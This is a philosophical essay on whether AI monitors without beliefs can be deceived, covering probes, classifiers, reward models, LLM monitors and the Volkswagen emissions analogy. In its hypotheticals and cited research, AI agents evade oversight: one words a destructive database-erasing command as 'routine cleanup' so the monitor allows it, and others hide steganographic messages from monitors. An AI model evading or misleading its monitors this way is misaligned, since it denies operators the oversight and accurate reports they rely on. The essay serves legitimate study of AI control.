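# Whether AI monitors and classifiers without beliefs can be deceived

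## What automated monitors do and what deception ordinarily means

Companies that run AI systems use automated monitors to check on them. A monitor reads another system's outputs, reasoning or actions and allows, flags or blocks them. When a monitor lets something harmful through, and the system it watches behaved in a way that made this more likely, it is natural to say that the system deceived the monitor. But philosophers usually define deception as causing a false belief, and a monitor may be just a formula that turns text into a number. If the formula has no beliefs, either "deceived" is the wrong word or the usual definition is too narrow.

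### How a classifier reaches a verdict

The basic component of most monitors is a classifier, a program that assigns an input to a category, usually by computing a score and comparing it with a threshold. The standard teaching example, from Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, is a spam filter that gives one email a score of 0.99 and another 0.51. At a threshold of 0.5, the filter moves both to the spam folder, but at 0.95 it moves only the first. Google warns that the score "is not reality".

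Suppose a monitor watches an AI agent working on a company's servers, and the agent issues a command that will erase the only copy of a customer database. The monitor converts the command into numbers and combines them into a score of 0.04, on a scale where 1 means "harmful". The operator (the people or organisation that run the monitor and rely on it) has set the threshold at 0.5. Because the score is below the threshold, the monitor's verdict, meaning the output on which it acts, is "allow", and the command erases the database. Engineers call this error a false negative. The opposite error, a false positive, occurs when the monitor blocks a harmless command.

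That verdict depends largely on where the operator set the threshold. If the threshold had been 0.03, the monitor would have stopped the command at the same score. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) chose thresholds for their misuse monitors at Google DeepMind by balancing false positives against false negatives, giving the most weight to false alarms on innocent traffic. An "allow" from such a monitor means something closer to "not suspicious enough to interrupt" than to "safe".

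### From keyword filters to models that reason

Monitors vary widely in complexity. The simplest is a keyword filter, which flags any text that contains a string on a forbidden list and computes no score. Current systems still use fixed lists. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company's coding agent has a built-in list of tools that cannot change anything, such as file reads and text searches, and actions on the list skip the classifier.

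A probe is a small classifier that works on another model's internals. As a language model processes text it computes a long list of numbers, its activations, for every token (a word or a piece of one). The probe takes the activations from one layer and boils them down to a score. For the simplest kind, a linear probe, the score is

$$s = \sigma\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^{\top}x_j + b\right)$$

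where $n$ is the number of tokens, $x_j$ holds the activations at token $j$, $w$ and $b$ are numbers that training has fixed, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the part in brackets comes to −3.18, the score is 0.04. That is the whole mechanism.

Probes need little extra compute, because the monitored model computes its activations anyway. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) found that they used about a million times less compute than medium-sized language-model monitors that performed about as well. But when both were set to raise false alarms on 1% of ordinary conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, compared with 55% for the best language model.

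The term "trained classifier" usually refers to one that takes text as its input, although a probe, which takes a different input, is also a trained classifier. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes how developers build a text classifier. They write a safety policy, collect thousands of examples of safe and unsafe content under that policy, and train the classifier on the examples. The classifier never receives the policy itself. It learns a boundary that separates the unsafe examples from the safe ones, and the developers have to test whether that boundary matches the policy on new inputs.

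Reward models score outputs so that developers can use the scores to train another model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a book-length introduction, describes the usual procedure. A person picks the better of two responses to the same prompt $x$, preferring $y^+$ to $y^-$. Developers then train the reward model $r$ to give the preferred response the higher score, $r(x,y^+) > r(x,y^-)$. After enough comparisons, the reward model can score responses that no person has looked at. It then serves as what *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of such methods, calls "a proxy for human judgment".

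A monitor's score determines whether an action is allowed or blocked, without changing the monitored system, whereas a reward model's score is used to change the system it judges. Training adjusts the judged model to produce more of whatever scores well, which is why the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes reward models as an "optimization target". (Developers add a penalty that keeps the judged model from drifting too far from where it started.) When a reward model gives a high score to an answer that sounds right but is wrong, it doesn't let a harmful action through at that moment, but it makes the judged model slightly more likely to give similar answers. Over many rounds of training, the judged model can come to give them regularly.

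The most complex monitors are language models that write out reasoning before they give a verdict. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, for example, takes a written policy and a piece of content, works through how the policy applies, and outputs a conclusion. A monitor like this doesn't need a threshold, since a language model with the right prompt can return "allow" or "block" directly. Anthropic used a monitor of this kind to check its coding agent's riskier actions. A quick yes-or-no filter, instructed to err towards blocking, checks each action, and those it flags go to a slower pass with written reasoning. On 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the full pipeline let through 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented, an error that is quite hard to describe without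 saying that the monitor "thought" something.

Operators often combine several of these monitors. Kramár and colleagues used a probe's score to decide cases where it was very high or very low, and passed the uncertain cases, 8% of the total in one setup, to a language model. The combination had a lower error rate than either part alone, though the error bars were wide. So "the monitor" in a sentence about deception may refer to a word list, a formula and a reasoning model together, and it may be possible to deceive some of these parts but not others.

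### The traditional definition of deception

Under what James Edwin Mahon calls the traditional definition, to deceive is to intentionally cause a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false (*The Definition of Lying and Deception*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008).

This definition sets conditions on both the deceiver and the target, which is the person or system the deceiver aims to deceive. The deceiver-side conditions are that the deceiver acts intentionally and knows, or at least believes, that the thing is false. The target-side condition is that the target has a false belief. Mahon does not restrict the target to human beings, and reads the definition as covering anything that can have beliefs, possibly including chimpanzees, dogs and infants. A machine with beliefs would presumably qualify as well.

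Philosophers have disputed what the definition requires of both the deceiver and the deceived. On the deceiver's side, some deny that deception has to be intentional. Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and Paul concludes that the talk is about C. S. Lewis. A few philosophers would say that she deceived him, but many others hold that she only misled him. Others object that the deceiver need not believe that what he conveys is false. Michael has no opinion about whether a bridge is safe, but he convinces Gertrude that it is, and it turns out to be dangerous. On a common revision of the definition, Michael has deceived her.

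A further objection concerns how the belief is caused. If Andrew makes Ben believe in English vampires by operating on his brain, he hasn't deceived Ben, but he has if he writes a book that purports to prove they exist and Ben is convinced by reading it. On the version of the definition that Mahon has put forward elsewhere, the difference is that a deceiver works by producing evidence. This matters for machines because some inputs that make a classifier fail look more like the operation than the book.

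"Deceive," unlike "lie," is also what philosophers call a success verb, because deceiving requires a result in the other person. If Sophie falsely tells Nicole that she got no homework today and Nicole doesn't believe her, Sophie has lied but has not deceived Nicole. So nobody can establish that an AI system deceived a monitor without looking at what happened in the monitor. Looking only at the AI system would establish at most an attempt, however plain its intentions.

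What exactly has to happen? Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, in a paper of 1977 that much of the later literature builds on, allowed four outcomes in the target:

1. The target gains a false belief, as Ben does from the book.
2. The target keeps a false belief that he or she would otherwise have given up.
3. The target loses a true belief. Someone might deliberately distract a forgetful person so that a memory goes for good.
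4. The target never gains a true belief. Someone might hide part of the newspaper so that a reader does not find out about an earthquake abroad.

Chisholm and Feehan counted letting these things happen as well as making them happen, which gives eight forms in all. Sakama and Caminada later translated the scheme into a formal logic of action and belief for use in AI research in *The Many Faces of Deception* (2010).

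Causing either of the last two outcomes may be wrong, but Mahon argues that it isn't deception, because a person who has lost a true belief, or never had it, is ignorant rather than mistaken. Someone who doesn't know the capital of Estonia is ignorant, for example, while someone who thinks it is Riga is mistaken.

The dispute affects how the scheme applies to machines. If the monitor in the erased-database example had beliefs, it could have gained the false belief that the command was safe, or only failed to gain the true belief that the command was harmful. For a language model that wrote "this is routine cleanup" before allowing the command, the false belief seems the better description. For a keyword filter that found no match, the most one could claim is that it failed to gain the true belief, and if Mahon is right, that would not amount to deception even in a person.

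### Where the definition and the machines come apart

All four outcomes concern what the target believes, and researchers who study deception by AI have kept that requirement. Sarkadi's *Deception* (2018) uses nearly the traditional definition, in which the deceiver acts so that an "interrogator" will believe something that the deceiver believes to be false. Later definitions require less of the deceiver but still require false beliefs in the target. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines deception as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in others in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, and says that an AI system need not literally have beliefs or goals to qualify. A later survey with the same main title, *AI Deception* (2025), sets aside whether the deceiving system has intentions but still requires the "receiver" to form incorrect beliefs and act on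 them.

That is a sensible place to stop for human users, since nobody doubts that they have beliefs. But Park and colleagues also list, among their examples of learned deception, AI agents that avoided detection by a safety test meant to weed out fast-replicating variants. If that was deception, it is unclear who or what held the false belief, since the test was a procedure. Perhaps the researchers who relied on the test believed something false, but then they were the target and the test was only the means. Engineers talk about monitors in a similar way. Anthropic withholds the coding agent's own prose from its monitor so that the agent can't "talk the classifier into making a bad call", a phrase that would normally describe persuading a person.

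Three claims each look right alone but can't all be true: deceiving a target requires some effect on what it believes, a keyword filter or a probe has no beliefs, and people and AI systems sometimes deceive filters and probes. Someone who accepts the first two has to say that nobody ever deceives a filter, and that people only bypass it, make it malfunction, or use it to deceive its operator. The alternatives are to credit the filter with beliefs in some undemanding sense, or to redefine deception in terms of how the target responds.

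The cases that make this more than a quarrel over a word come from AI safety and computer security.

An AI system evades a monitor when it acts, or presents its reasoning, in a way that leads the monitor to allow something the operator would have wanted stopped. According to the Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report*, the International AI Safety Report of 2026 found that models had become better over the previous year at undermining attempts at oversight.

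An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered, often in ways people can't notice, so that a classifier misclassifies it. The attacker may have every intention that the traditional definition of deception requires, even if the target is a program that only sorts pictures.

Steganographic collusion is cooperation between AI systems through messages hidden in text that a monitor would classify as ordinary. The monitor's verdict may be correct about the text's surface content, so if this is deception at all, it most resembles concealing information, as when someone hides part of a newspaper from a reader.

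## The argument that only a believer can be deceived

The simplest answer to whether anyone can deceive a classifier is no, and the argument for it is short:

1. To deceive a target, one must cause it to have a false belief, or to keep one.
2. A classifier has no beliefs.
3. Therefore nobody can deceive a classifier.

On this view, getting harmful material past a classifier isn't deception, just as picking a man's pocket isn't conning him, though he loses the money either way.

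The argument also works with looser definitions of deception. Chisholm and Feehan also counted it as deception to make someone lose a true belief or to keep someone from gaining one. But something that can't have beliefs has none to lose, and hiding information doesn't keep it from gaining a belief, because it couldn't have gained one anyway. Dropping the requirement that the deceiver act intentionally makes no difference either, because it applies only to the deceiver.

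A speaker can deceive an eavesdropper, so a monitor isn't immune to deception just because it usually reads text meant for somebody else. In an example from Mahon's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mickey and Danny think that the FBI is tapping their phone, and Mickey says that the pick-up is at midnight tomorrow, hoping that the agents will believe it. He hasn't lied to the agents, since he wasn't addressing them, but if they believe him, he has deceived them.

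The same entry gives a contrasting case, in which a person mistakes a waxed dummy for a human being. The person can lie to the dummy, because lying depends on what the speaker believes about the listener, but can't deceive it, because a dummy can't hold a false belief. If the argument is right, an AI agent that mistook its monitor for a human reviewer could lie to the monitor but not deceive it, even if the lie worked.

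### What belief adds

The best reason to think that deception requires belief is that, without that requirement, deception is hard to distinguish from other ways of getting past someone. A burglar can evade a warehouse guard by coming in on a side the guard doesn't patrol, or by hiding in a crate until the guard goes home. He can disable the guard by drugging his coffee, jam his senses by shining a floodlight in his eyes, or force him at knifepoint to unlock the door. Or he can put on overalls and say he has come to fix the boiler. All of these methods are deliberate and get the burglar inside, but only the last gets the guard to open the door because he believes something false.

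Hiding is less clear-cut. A guard who looks around a warehouse and sees nobody will usually believe it is empty. A burglar hiding in a crate sustains that belief, so he deceives the guard. If the guard is asleep, the burglar has only kept out of sight. Whether hiding counts as deceiving therefore depends on what the guard believed, which fits the argument.

Deception can depend on belief even if some of the factors that help it succeed do not. In *Inside Deception*, Masters, Sarkadi and colleagues (2026) sorted the factors that deceivers exploit in people. Six appeared to work mainly by generating false belief and five by concealing the truth, while ten seemed to trigger reflexive action, as urgency does. A caller who says that your bank will close your account in ten minutes is using urgency to stop you from checking, but you give him the password because you believe that he works for the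 bank.

Cohen (2020), in *Manipulation and Deception*, rejects the common view that intentionally causing false beliefs defines deception, because he thinks some manipulation causes false beliefs without deceiving anyone. If he is right, a false belief is not enough for deception, but the argument about classifiers depends only on the weaker claim that deception requires one.

### Three people and three devices

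One can test that claim on pairs of cases in which somebody does much the same thing to a person and to a device.

A doorman who accepts a forged pass believes that the visitor works in the building, and this belief affects other things he does. He tells a colleague that an employee came in at nine, and tomorrow he may wave the visitor through without looking at the pass. When someone opens a lock with a copied key, the key lifts the pins to the right height and the cylinder turns. Hardly anyone would say that this person deceived the lock. The lock is a bit too easy a case, though, because it made no error. It is designed to open for keys of a certain shape, and the copy has that shape.

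A vending machine that accepts a metal slug makes a mistake. It is meant to tell coins from other pieces of metal, and it does so by checking properties such as size and weight against set ranges, so it is effectively a classifier. A cashier who accepts the same slug makes the same error, but only she has a view about the coin that she can use for other purposes and later give up. She will count it in the day's takings and insist to her manager that the customer paid, and she may check the till if someone warns her about slugs. The machine adds one coin's worth of credit and releases a chocolate bar, and a warning can't correct it because a technician has to change the ranges. This case is the best starting point for arguing that deception shouldn't require belief, since it shows that a system can make an error without believing anything.

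If an intruder crosses a yard slowly enough, a motion sensor never triggers. Its output is the same as for an empty yard, but no part of it believes the yard is empty. If a guard at the window notices a motionless shape and takes it for a bush, as the intruder hoped, the intruder has deceived him. If the guard is reading a newspaper and notices nothing, the intruder has only slipped past him. Whether the same crossing is deception therefore depends on what the guard came to believe. The contrast between these two guard cases is better evidence for the argument than the contrast between the guard and the sensor, because it can't be attributed to a prejudice against machines.

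A keyword filter that finds no match is like the sensor, and a probe that gives a destructive command a score of 0.04 is more like the vending machine.

### Definitions that relax only the deceiver's side

Although researchers who work on deception by AI are wary of crediting machines with minds, their definitions still require beliefs in the target.

The definition of deception in Park and colleagues' *AI Deception* requires "false beliefs in others". A probe counts as one of these others because it is separate from the AI system it watches, but if it has no beliefs, it has no false ones, and the definition doesn't apply.

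In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney (2024) calls a statement deceptive if it tends to move "its addressee's beliefs" away from those she would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions. Under these conditions, she has all the available relevant information and enough time to think. If a reader gives a claim a probability of 60% but would settle on 70% under semi-ideal conditions, a statement that moves her to either 50% or 95% counts as deceptive.

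Even if a probe's score is treated as a probability of this kind, Tarsney's definition can't be applied to the probe, because it also depends on what the probe would endorse if it had all the relevant information and time to deliberate, and there is no answer to that question. Given the same activations, the probe will return 0.04 however long anyone waits, and it can't take in the documentation that would show what the command destroys. One could at least try giving a language-model monitor the information and the time. Tarsney has human addressees in mind, but when he describes automated systems that would watch other AI systems, he suggests telling the watched systems as little as possible about them, "so that they cannot effectively strategize to deceive it". His definition doesn't cover that use of "deceive".

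Dung (2025) writes in *A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models* that the capacity to deceive requires at least "being able to produce false beliefs in others" to achieve one's own goals. He compares systems along five dimensions, all of which describe the deceiver: skillfulness, learning, deceptive inclination, explicitness and situational awareness. Thormann's draft paper, *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, quotes a fuller wording from Dung that also allows for targets "failing to acquire some true beliefs". The keyword filter fits this wording if it is read literally, but no deceiver causes the filter's failure to acquire true beliefs, because it would fail whatever anyone did.

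Apollo Research's *Understanding strategic deception and deceptive alignment* (2023) takes the broadest view of who can be a target. Apollo, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, defines strategic deception as "attempting to systematically cause a false belief in another entity" to accomplish some outcome. It accepts as a target anything "that can be said to have beliefs", including other AI systems. A probe could count if it only has to be described as having beliefs, but if the description has to be true, a probe is no more a target here than under the other definitions. Apollo also counts attempts, so an agent might qualify as strategically deceptive by trying to mislead a monitor that it wrongly took to have beliefs, but this would not show that anything had happened in the monitor.

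Tarsney relaxes the requirement for the deceiver but not for the target because it is highly controversial whether present AI systems have beliefs or intentions, while a system that can talk its operators into connecting it to other computers is dangerous "regardless of what's going on inside its head". When the target is also an AI system, whether it has beliefs is just as controversial, but that question can't be set aside in the same way. One can ignore the deceiver's mind because the effect that matters occurs in the person it misleads. If one ignores the target's mind as well, all that remains is that one system did something and another then gave a wrong verdict, which is also true when one system overloads another and crashes it.

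One compromise is to replace belief with a weaker state. Thormann does this for both the deceiver and the deceived, and *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) does it with a purely behavioural test.

### Fooled machines and deceived animals

People say they fooled a detector. If that is literally true, and fooling is a kind of deceiving, then one can deceive something without beliefs. The usual reply is that such talk is metaphorical, like saying a car refuses to start.

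A speaker should be able to use a metaphor and then deny what it literally implies without contradiction. "The car refuses to start, though of course it has no will of its own" and "the slug fooled the machine, though of course the machine didn't think anything" are both fine. But "the slug fooled the cashier, though she didn't think anything about it" sounds like a contradiction. This favours the reply, because "fooled" seems to imply a belief when said of the cashier but not when said of the machine.

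However, people use this supposed metaphor selectively. They say that a slug fooled the vending machine, but rarely that a copied key fooled the lock, and never that a brick fooled the window. The word seems to fit when a device is meant to tell things apart and misclassifies something because it resembles the right kind of thing. That makes "fool" look more like "memory" in computing, which began as a comparison with people and now has a literal technical meaning. If "fool" has acquired a second meaning in the same way, the disclaimer would also sound fine, so the test can't distinguish a metaphor from a second meaning.

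I think most philosophers would accept the argument, but it shows only that nobody deceives a classifier in the sense in which people deceive each other. It doesn't settle whether that is the sense operators should care about.

"Deceive" doesn't sound metaphorical when the target is a dog, so animal cases are harder to dismiss. A man who pretends to throw a ball deceives his dog, and the traditional definition can accept this if dogs have beliefs. A dog that runs out, searches the grass and comes back to look at the man's hand behaves as though it had believed the ball was out there.

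Simpler responses are more of a problem for the argument. Thormann discusses animal warning calls that may both signal a predator and prompt flight. If the same stimulus always produces the same response, there is no reason to credit the animal with a separate belief about the predator. Suppose a bird gives a false alarm to clear its rivals off some food, and they flee by reflex. A defender of the argument has to say that the bird didn't deceive them. This counts against the argument, since biologists have definitions of deception that cover such cases without mentioning belief.

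### Monitors that may have beliefs

The discussion so far has accepted that classifiers have no beliefs, which is a safe claim about a keyword filter. But some monitors are language models, and philosophers disagree about whether those have beliefs. Dung and Thormann (2026) call people "inflationists" if they think mental states play a key role in explaining what language models can do. Some inflationists think the models have only representations, others think they have beliefs and desires, and Cappelen and Dever think they have full-fledged intentional agency.

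One argument that language models have beliefs, which Thormann attributes to Goldstein and Lederman as well as to Cappelen and Dever, starts from behaviour. We explain what people do by citing their beliefs and desires, because describing their neurons would be much less useful. Goldstein and Lederman argue that beliefs and desires also explain what language models do better than weights and token prediction can. Anthropic's monitor, which often recognised a danger but misjudged whether the user had consented, is a fair example of what they mean.

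Critics reply that the models' behaviour is too unstable to fit a settled set of beliefs, or that the models only repeat patterns from their training text. Others suggest that a model plays a role, so any beliefs belong to the character rather than the model. On this view, if an operator prompts a model to act as a security reviewer and an agent misleads it, the agent has deceived a fictional character, though any resulting damage, such as an erased database, is real. Role-play also complicates experiments. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that when researchers try to change what a model believes, it is hard to tell whether they have succeeded or the model is only playing along.

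The other case for attributing beliefs to a model is based on its internal activations. Researchers feed a language model true and false statements, record its activations, and train a probe to predict from these which statements are true. If the probe does well, the activation pattern it detects is a candidate for a belief. Levinstein and Herrmann have questioned whether such patterns qualify, and according to Thormann they set four conditions. The patterns must be accurate where the model ought to know the answer, consistent with one another, and similar across topics, and the model must use them to produce its output.

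Suppose a language-model monitor writes "the user asked for this deletion" and allows the command. That sentence alone doesn't show that the monitor believed it. *AI Deception*, the survey by Park and colleagues, describes a model that explained at length why it suspected a particular person of a crime, when measurements showed that it had chosen the suspect by race. For a monitor, then, the condition about use is probably the most important. An operator could investigate whether the monitor would have represented the fact that the user never asked for the deletion, and blocked the command, if the record had shown this. The answer might well vary from one monitor to another.

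Even good evidence about use wouldn't settle the matter for everyone, because philosophers disagree about what belief is even in people. Some functionalists think the right pattern of behaviour is enough for belief. Representationalists also require internal states with suitable content and causal powers. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda choose a functional view partly because it is more liberal.

The claim that monitors have no beliefs becomes doubtful somewhere between the keyword filter and the reasoning model. Complexity alone is a poor guide to where, and a more useful test is what a system can do with the information behind its verdict. Thormann requires a similar flexibility even for his weaker substitute for belief. The system's behaviour must depend on both its information and its aim, so that changing either can change what it does. A thermostat with an adjustable target meets this condition,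 while a table does not. But the thermostat's states concern only temperature, and Thormann doesn't think it has beliefs in the ordinary sense.

A probe is similar to the thermostat. The operator can move the threshold, but the monitor only compares a score of 0.04 with that threshold. A typical trained text classifier draws a more complicated boundary, and a reward model gives a score that developers use in training, but neither can use what it has computed about a text to answer a different question about it. A prompted language model can, so an operator can ask the model that returned "allow" what the command would erase, who requested it, and what evidence would change the verdict, and then check whether the answers are consistent.

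The doubt therefore starts with prompted language models, including those that return only "allow" or "block", and it is stronger when a monitor writes out reasoning that its verdict actually depends on. It doesn't apply to probes just because they read a language model's activations. If the watched model believes that its command is harmful and the probe scores the command at 0.04, that true belief is the watched model's, not the probe's.

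The view that only a believer can be deceived has an uncomfortable result when monitors work in combination. Suppose an agent describes a destructive command as "routine cleanup", and a trained text classifier and then a language model both allow it because of that description. If language models have beliefs and text classifiers don't, the agent deceived the language model but not the classifier, even though it got past both with the same description.

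## Deceiving people through the monitor they rely on

An agent that gets the same description past a monitor's language model and its classifier may have deceived only the operator, who runs the monitor to learn what the AI systems are doing. The monitor would then be just the instrument of the deception, like an odometer that someone winds back to deceive the buyer of a used car. On this view, we don't have to say that the description deceived the language model but not the classifier.

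Deception of this kind takes several steps. In the case of the erased database, the agent describes its command as "routine cleanup", and the monitor gives the command a low score and allows it. A log records the verdict, or a dashboard shows green for that hour. The operator looks at the dashboard and concludes that the agent has done nothing harmful. Only this last step requires a belief, which the operator forms from the colour on the dashboard and may hold without ever seeing the words "routine cleanup".

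This also makes it less important how the agent got past the monitor. Even if its input worked more by interfering with the classifier's internal processing than by anything like persuasion, the operator still received misleading evidence.

### The Volkswagen case

The best-documented example is the software in Volkswagen diesel cars that recognised an official emissions test and changed how the engine ran. Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof (2020), described how it worked in a case brought by a used-car buyer. When the software detected the standard European driving cycle on a test bench, it switched the engine to a mode that fed more exhaust gas back into the cylinders, which lowered nitrogen oxide emissions. On the road, the engine recirculated less exhaust gas and emitted more nitrogen oxides. The car met the legal limit only in the test mode, and its official approval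 depended on the test.

The equipment accurately recorded how little the car emitted on the test bench. Unlike a vending machine that accepts a slug, the test rig made no mistake. The error came when somebody concluded from that reading that the car would run the same way on the road.

According to the Bundesgerichtshof, Volkswagen deceived the Federal Motor Transport Authority, which approves vehicles in Germany. By using the software, Volkswagen gave the authority the false impression that the engine ran on the test bench as it did in normal driving. Volkswagen's appeal didn't challenge this finding, so the court didn't need to defend it at length.

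Volkswagen also pleaded guilty in the United States. In a statement of facts agreed with the US Department of Justice, it admitted that its employees had agreed to deceive American regulators and customers, and that its cars sometimes emitted 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. The statement uses different verbs for the tests, which the software was meant to "detect, evade and defeat". This wording is only weak evidence, because the lawyers who chose it weren't trying to settle what can be deceived, but it fits the view that the tests were a means of deceiving the regulators.

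The American case is a less clear example than the German one, because the software was not the only thing that misled the regulators. Volkswagen employees also met the regulators' staff and lied to them, saying that the cars complied, which would have been deception even without a test rig.

### Reading every verdict or waiting for an alert

How well the Volkswagen case applies to AI monitors depends on what the operator does with the verdicts. Suppose she reads each one, sees "allow" beside the agent's harmful command, and comes to believe that the command is harmless. This is the simplest of Chisholm and Feehan's outcomes, in which the target gains a false belief. But like the officials, she has to draw the conclusion herself. If she takes "allow" to mean only that the score was below 0.5, her belief is true and the agent hasn't deceived her.

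She shouldn't conclude much from one verdict anyway. Suppose that one command in 1,000 is destructive, and that the monitor flags half of the destructive commands and 1% of the harmless ones. The probability that a command is destructive, given each verdict, is

$$P(\text{destructive}\mid\text{allow})=\frac{0.001\times0.5}{0.001\times0.5+0.999\times0.99}\approx0.0005$$

$$P(\text{destructive}\mid\text{flag})=\frac{0.001\times0.5}{0.001\times0.5+0.999\times0.01}\approx0.048$$

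An "allow" lowers the probability that the command is harmful from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 2,000, whereas a flag raises it to about 1 in 21. The operator had good reason to think the command was harmless before she saw the verdict. The agent's wording helped it mainly by avoiding a flag that would have made her look more closely.

An operator who sees only alerts never learns about the command, and as long as the monitor raises no alert, she believes that the agent is doing nothing harmful. By avoiding an alert, the agent makes her keep a false belief that she would otherwise have given up, which is another of Chisholm and Feehan's outcomes. The case fits that description only if an alert would have changed her mind, which it would not have if she receives 300 alerts a day and closes them unread.

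An assumption she never thinks about may still be a belief, since people hold many beliefs without thinking about them, such as that the floor will bear their weight. A related question arose in England when about 86,000 owners of Volkswagen group cars sued, partly for deceit. The company argued that deceit required buyers to have been consciously aware of what it had implicitly told them about the cars (Waksman, 2021, *Crossley & Ors v Volkswagen Aktiengesellschaft & Ors*). During the hearing, a solicitor telephoned five of the owners. One said he "took for granted" that his car was legal, and another had "made an assumption". Waksman refused to dismiss the claim and left the legal question for trial.

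He drew on a criminal case, *DPP v Ray*, in which a man ordered a restaurant meal intending to pay, changed his mind after the main course, waited until the waiter left the room, and ran. A majority of the House of Lords treated this as deception, although the waiter had probably never consciously considered whether the man would pay. The waiter's assumption was true when he took the order and became false when the man changed his mind. The operator's belief that her data are safe likewise becomes false when the agent erases the database.

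Other judgments that Waksman discussed are less favourable. In disputes over how banks set interest rates, judges had said that customers who only assumed the rates were honest had not relied on any implied statement about them. One of those judges allowed that people may understand simple conduct without separately thinking about what it means, as when a bidder raises a paddle at an auction. A monitor's silence seems closer to the raised paddle, because operators set up alerts so that silence will have one simple meaning. In any case, these judges were asking whether people had relied on a representation, and an assumption can be false even if nobody has made a representation.

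The Bundesgerichtshof thought that buyers probably had no specific idea about emissions limits and took it for granted that the cars complied. It held that selling them the cars was equivalent to deceiving them directly. We can judge whether an operator has a false belief by what she does because of her assumption. If she leaves the agent's access in place, tells a customer that the data are safe, and would be astonished to learn otherwise, she has a false belief, whereas an operator with no view about the agent is only ignorant.

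### Unread logs and automatic actions

Now suppose that the monitor sends no alerts and records its verdicts in a log that nobody reads. At most, an agent that fools the monitor might keep the operator from gaining a true belief, which Mahon wouldn't count as deception. The agent doesn't really do even that, because nobody would have read a "flag" in the log either.

The log could still mislead somebody later. If an auditor opens it in March and finds a clean record for January, she forms a false belief then, perhaps after the operator has shut the agent down. Meanwhile, the operator may wrongly believe that somebody checks the logs. That belief helps the agent, but the agent didn't cause it.

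A pipeline in which the verdict triggers an action leaves even less room for deception. An "allow" verdict releases the command, the command erases the database, and no person learns about either. None of Chisholm and Feehan's four outcomes describes how the harm happened. The next morning a clerk may assure a customer that her records are safe, but the clerk would say the same if the agent had bypassed the monitor.

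One could treat the engineer who built the pipeline as the victim, since she trusted the monitor enough to connect its verdict to the action. She already trusted it before the agent ran, so the agent could only have sustained her trust. It did so only if she would have heard about a flag and reconsidered, which she wouldn't have if she had left the company.

### Whether a company can hold the false belief

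Perhaps the company believes something false even though none of its employees does. This is impossible if a company believes only what most of its employees believe. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert's account is less restrictive. She holds that a group believes something when its members are jointly committed to believing it as a body. A committee can adopt a compromise that no member privately accepts, and its members can still have an obligation to one another to speak and act accordingly.

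Voting can produce a similar gap. Suppose a company's rules count an agent as safe if the monitor reads every command, the monitor rarely misses anything, and this month's log is clean. Three managers vote on each condition separately. Each manager doubts a different condition, so all three pass two to one. The company's position is then that the agent is safe, although no manager thinks it is.

If the log was clean only because the agent had misled the monitor, the two managers who read it have a false belief about what the agent did that month. If nobody read the log, deception would require a more unusual arrangement. For example, a script might turn the log into a quarterly statement that the agent did nothing harmful, and the staff might have agreed in advance to treat whatever the script produces as the company's view. If that is enough for the company to have a belief, the agent has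 deceived the company without deceiving any person.

The main objection is that the company has adopted a position, which is different from believing it. A committee can adopt a position because it is convenient, but people can't usually believe things for that reason. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey gives the example of a tobacco company whose directors all know that smoking is dangerous but agree to maintain that it is safe. Gilbert's account seems to imply that the company believes what it says and so isn't lying. That is hard to accept, and it would be just as hard to accept that Volkswagen sincerely believed its cars were clean because its managers had agreed on that position.

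Under German law, a company's official position doesn't determine what it knows. To decide what Volkswagen knew, the Bundesgerichtshof looked at particular people, including the former head of development and former members of the management board. But the court was applying liability rules to the deceiver. It described the target of the deception as the authority.

If a company believes something because its procedures record a statement, act on it and would revise it in response to new data, then some monitors may have beliefs for the same reason. Anyone who uses this account of group belief to argue that the company is deceived even when nobody reads the monitor's log will therefore find it harder to treat the monitor as a mere instrument and deny that it was deceived too.

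### Systems that model only the monitor

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) notes that, on the standard view, deception must be intentional, so deceiving an operator also requires someone who means to mislead her. Volkswagen clearly acted intentionally. According to the statement of facts, one supervisor approved the software at a meeting in 2006 and told those present, in substance, not to get caught. The plan depended on keeping officials misinformed, because American regulators would not have certified a car they knew contained such a device.

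The software in the car, however, detected only a driving cycle. It had no information about regulators or their beliefs. The people who designed and approved the software were the ones who intended to mislead regulators.

An AI agent might resemble that software without having any such people behind it. Suppose that during training the agent completed more tasks when it called its commands "routine cleanup", because the monitor interrupted it less often. It has learned how the monitor responds but has no representation of the operator. She believes something false because of what the agent wrote, but only as a side effect. On the traditional definition, the agent hasn't deceived her, because it intended nothing about her, and it hasn't deceived the monitor either if the monitor has no beliefs.

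The survey *AI Deception* avoids this result because it doesn't require intention. It does require that the deceiving system benefit, and the agent benefits when the operator leaves its access in place. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* requires intention, but the intention can be to influence the target's actions rather than her beliefs. Under that definition, an agent that represented the operator only as something that might press a stop button could therefore deceive her, but one that represented only the monitor still couldn't.

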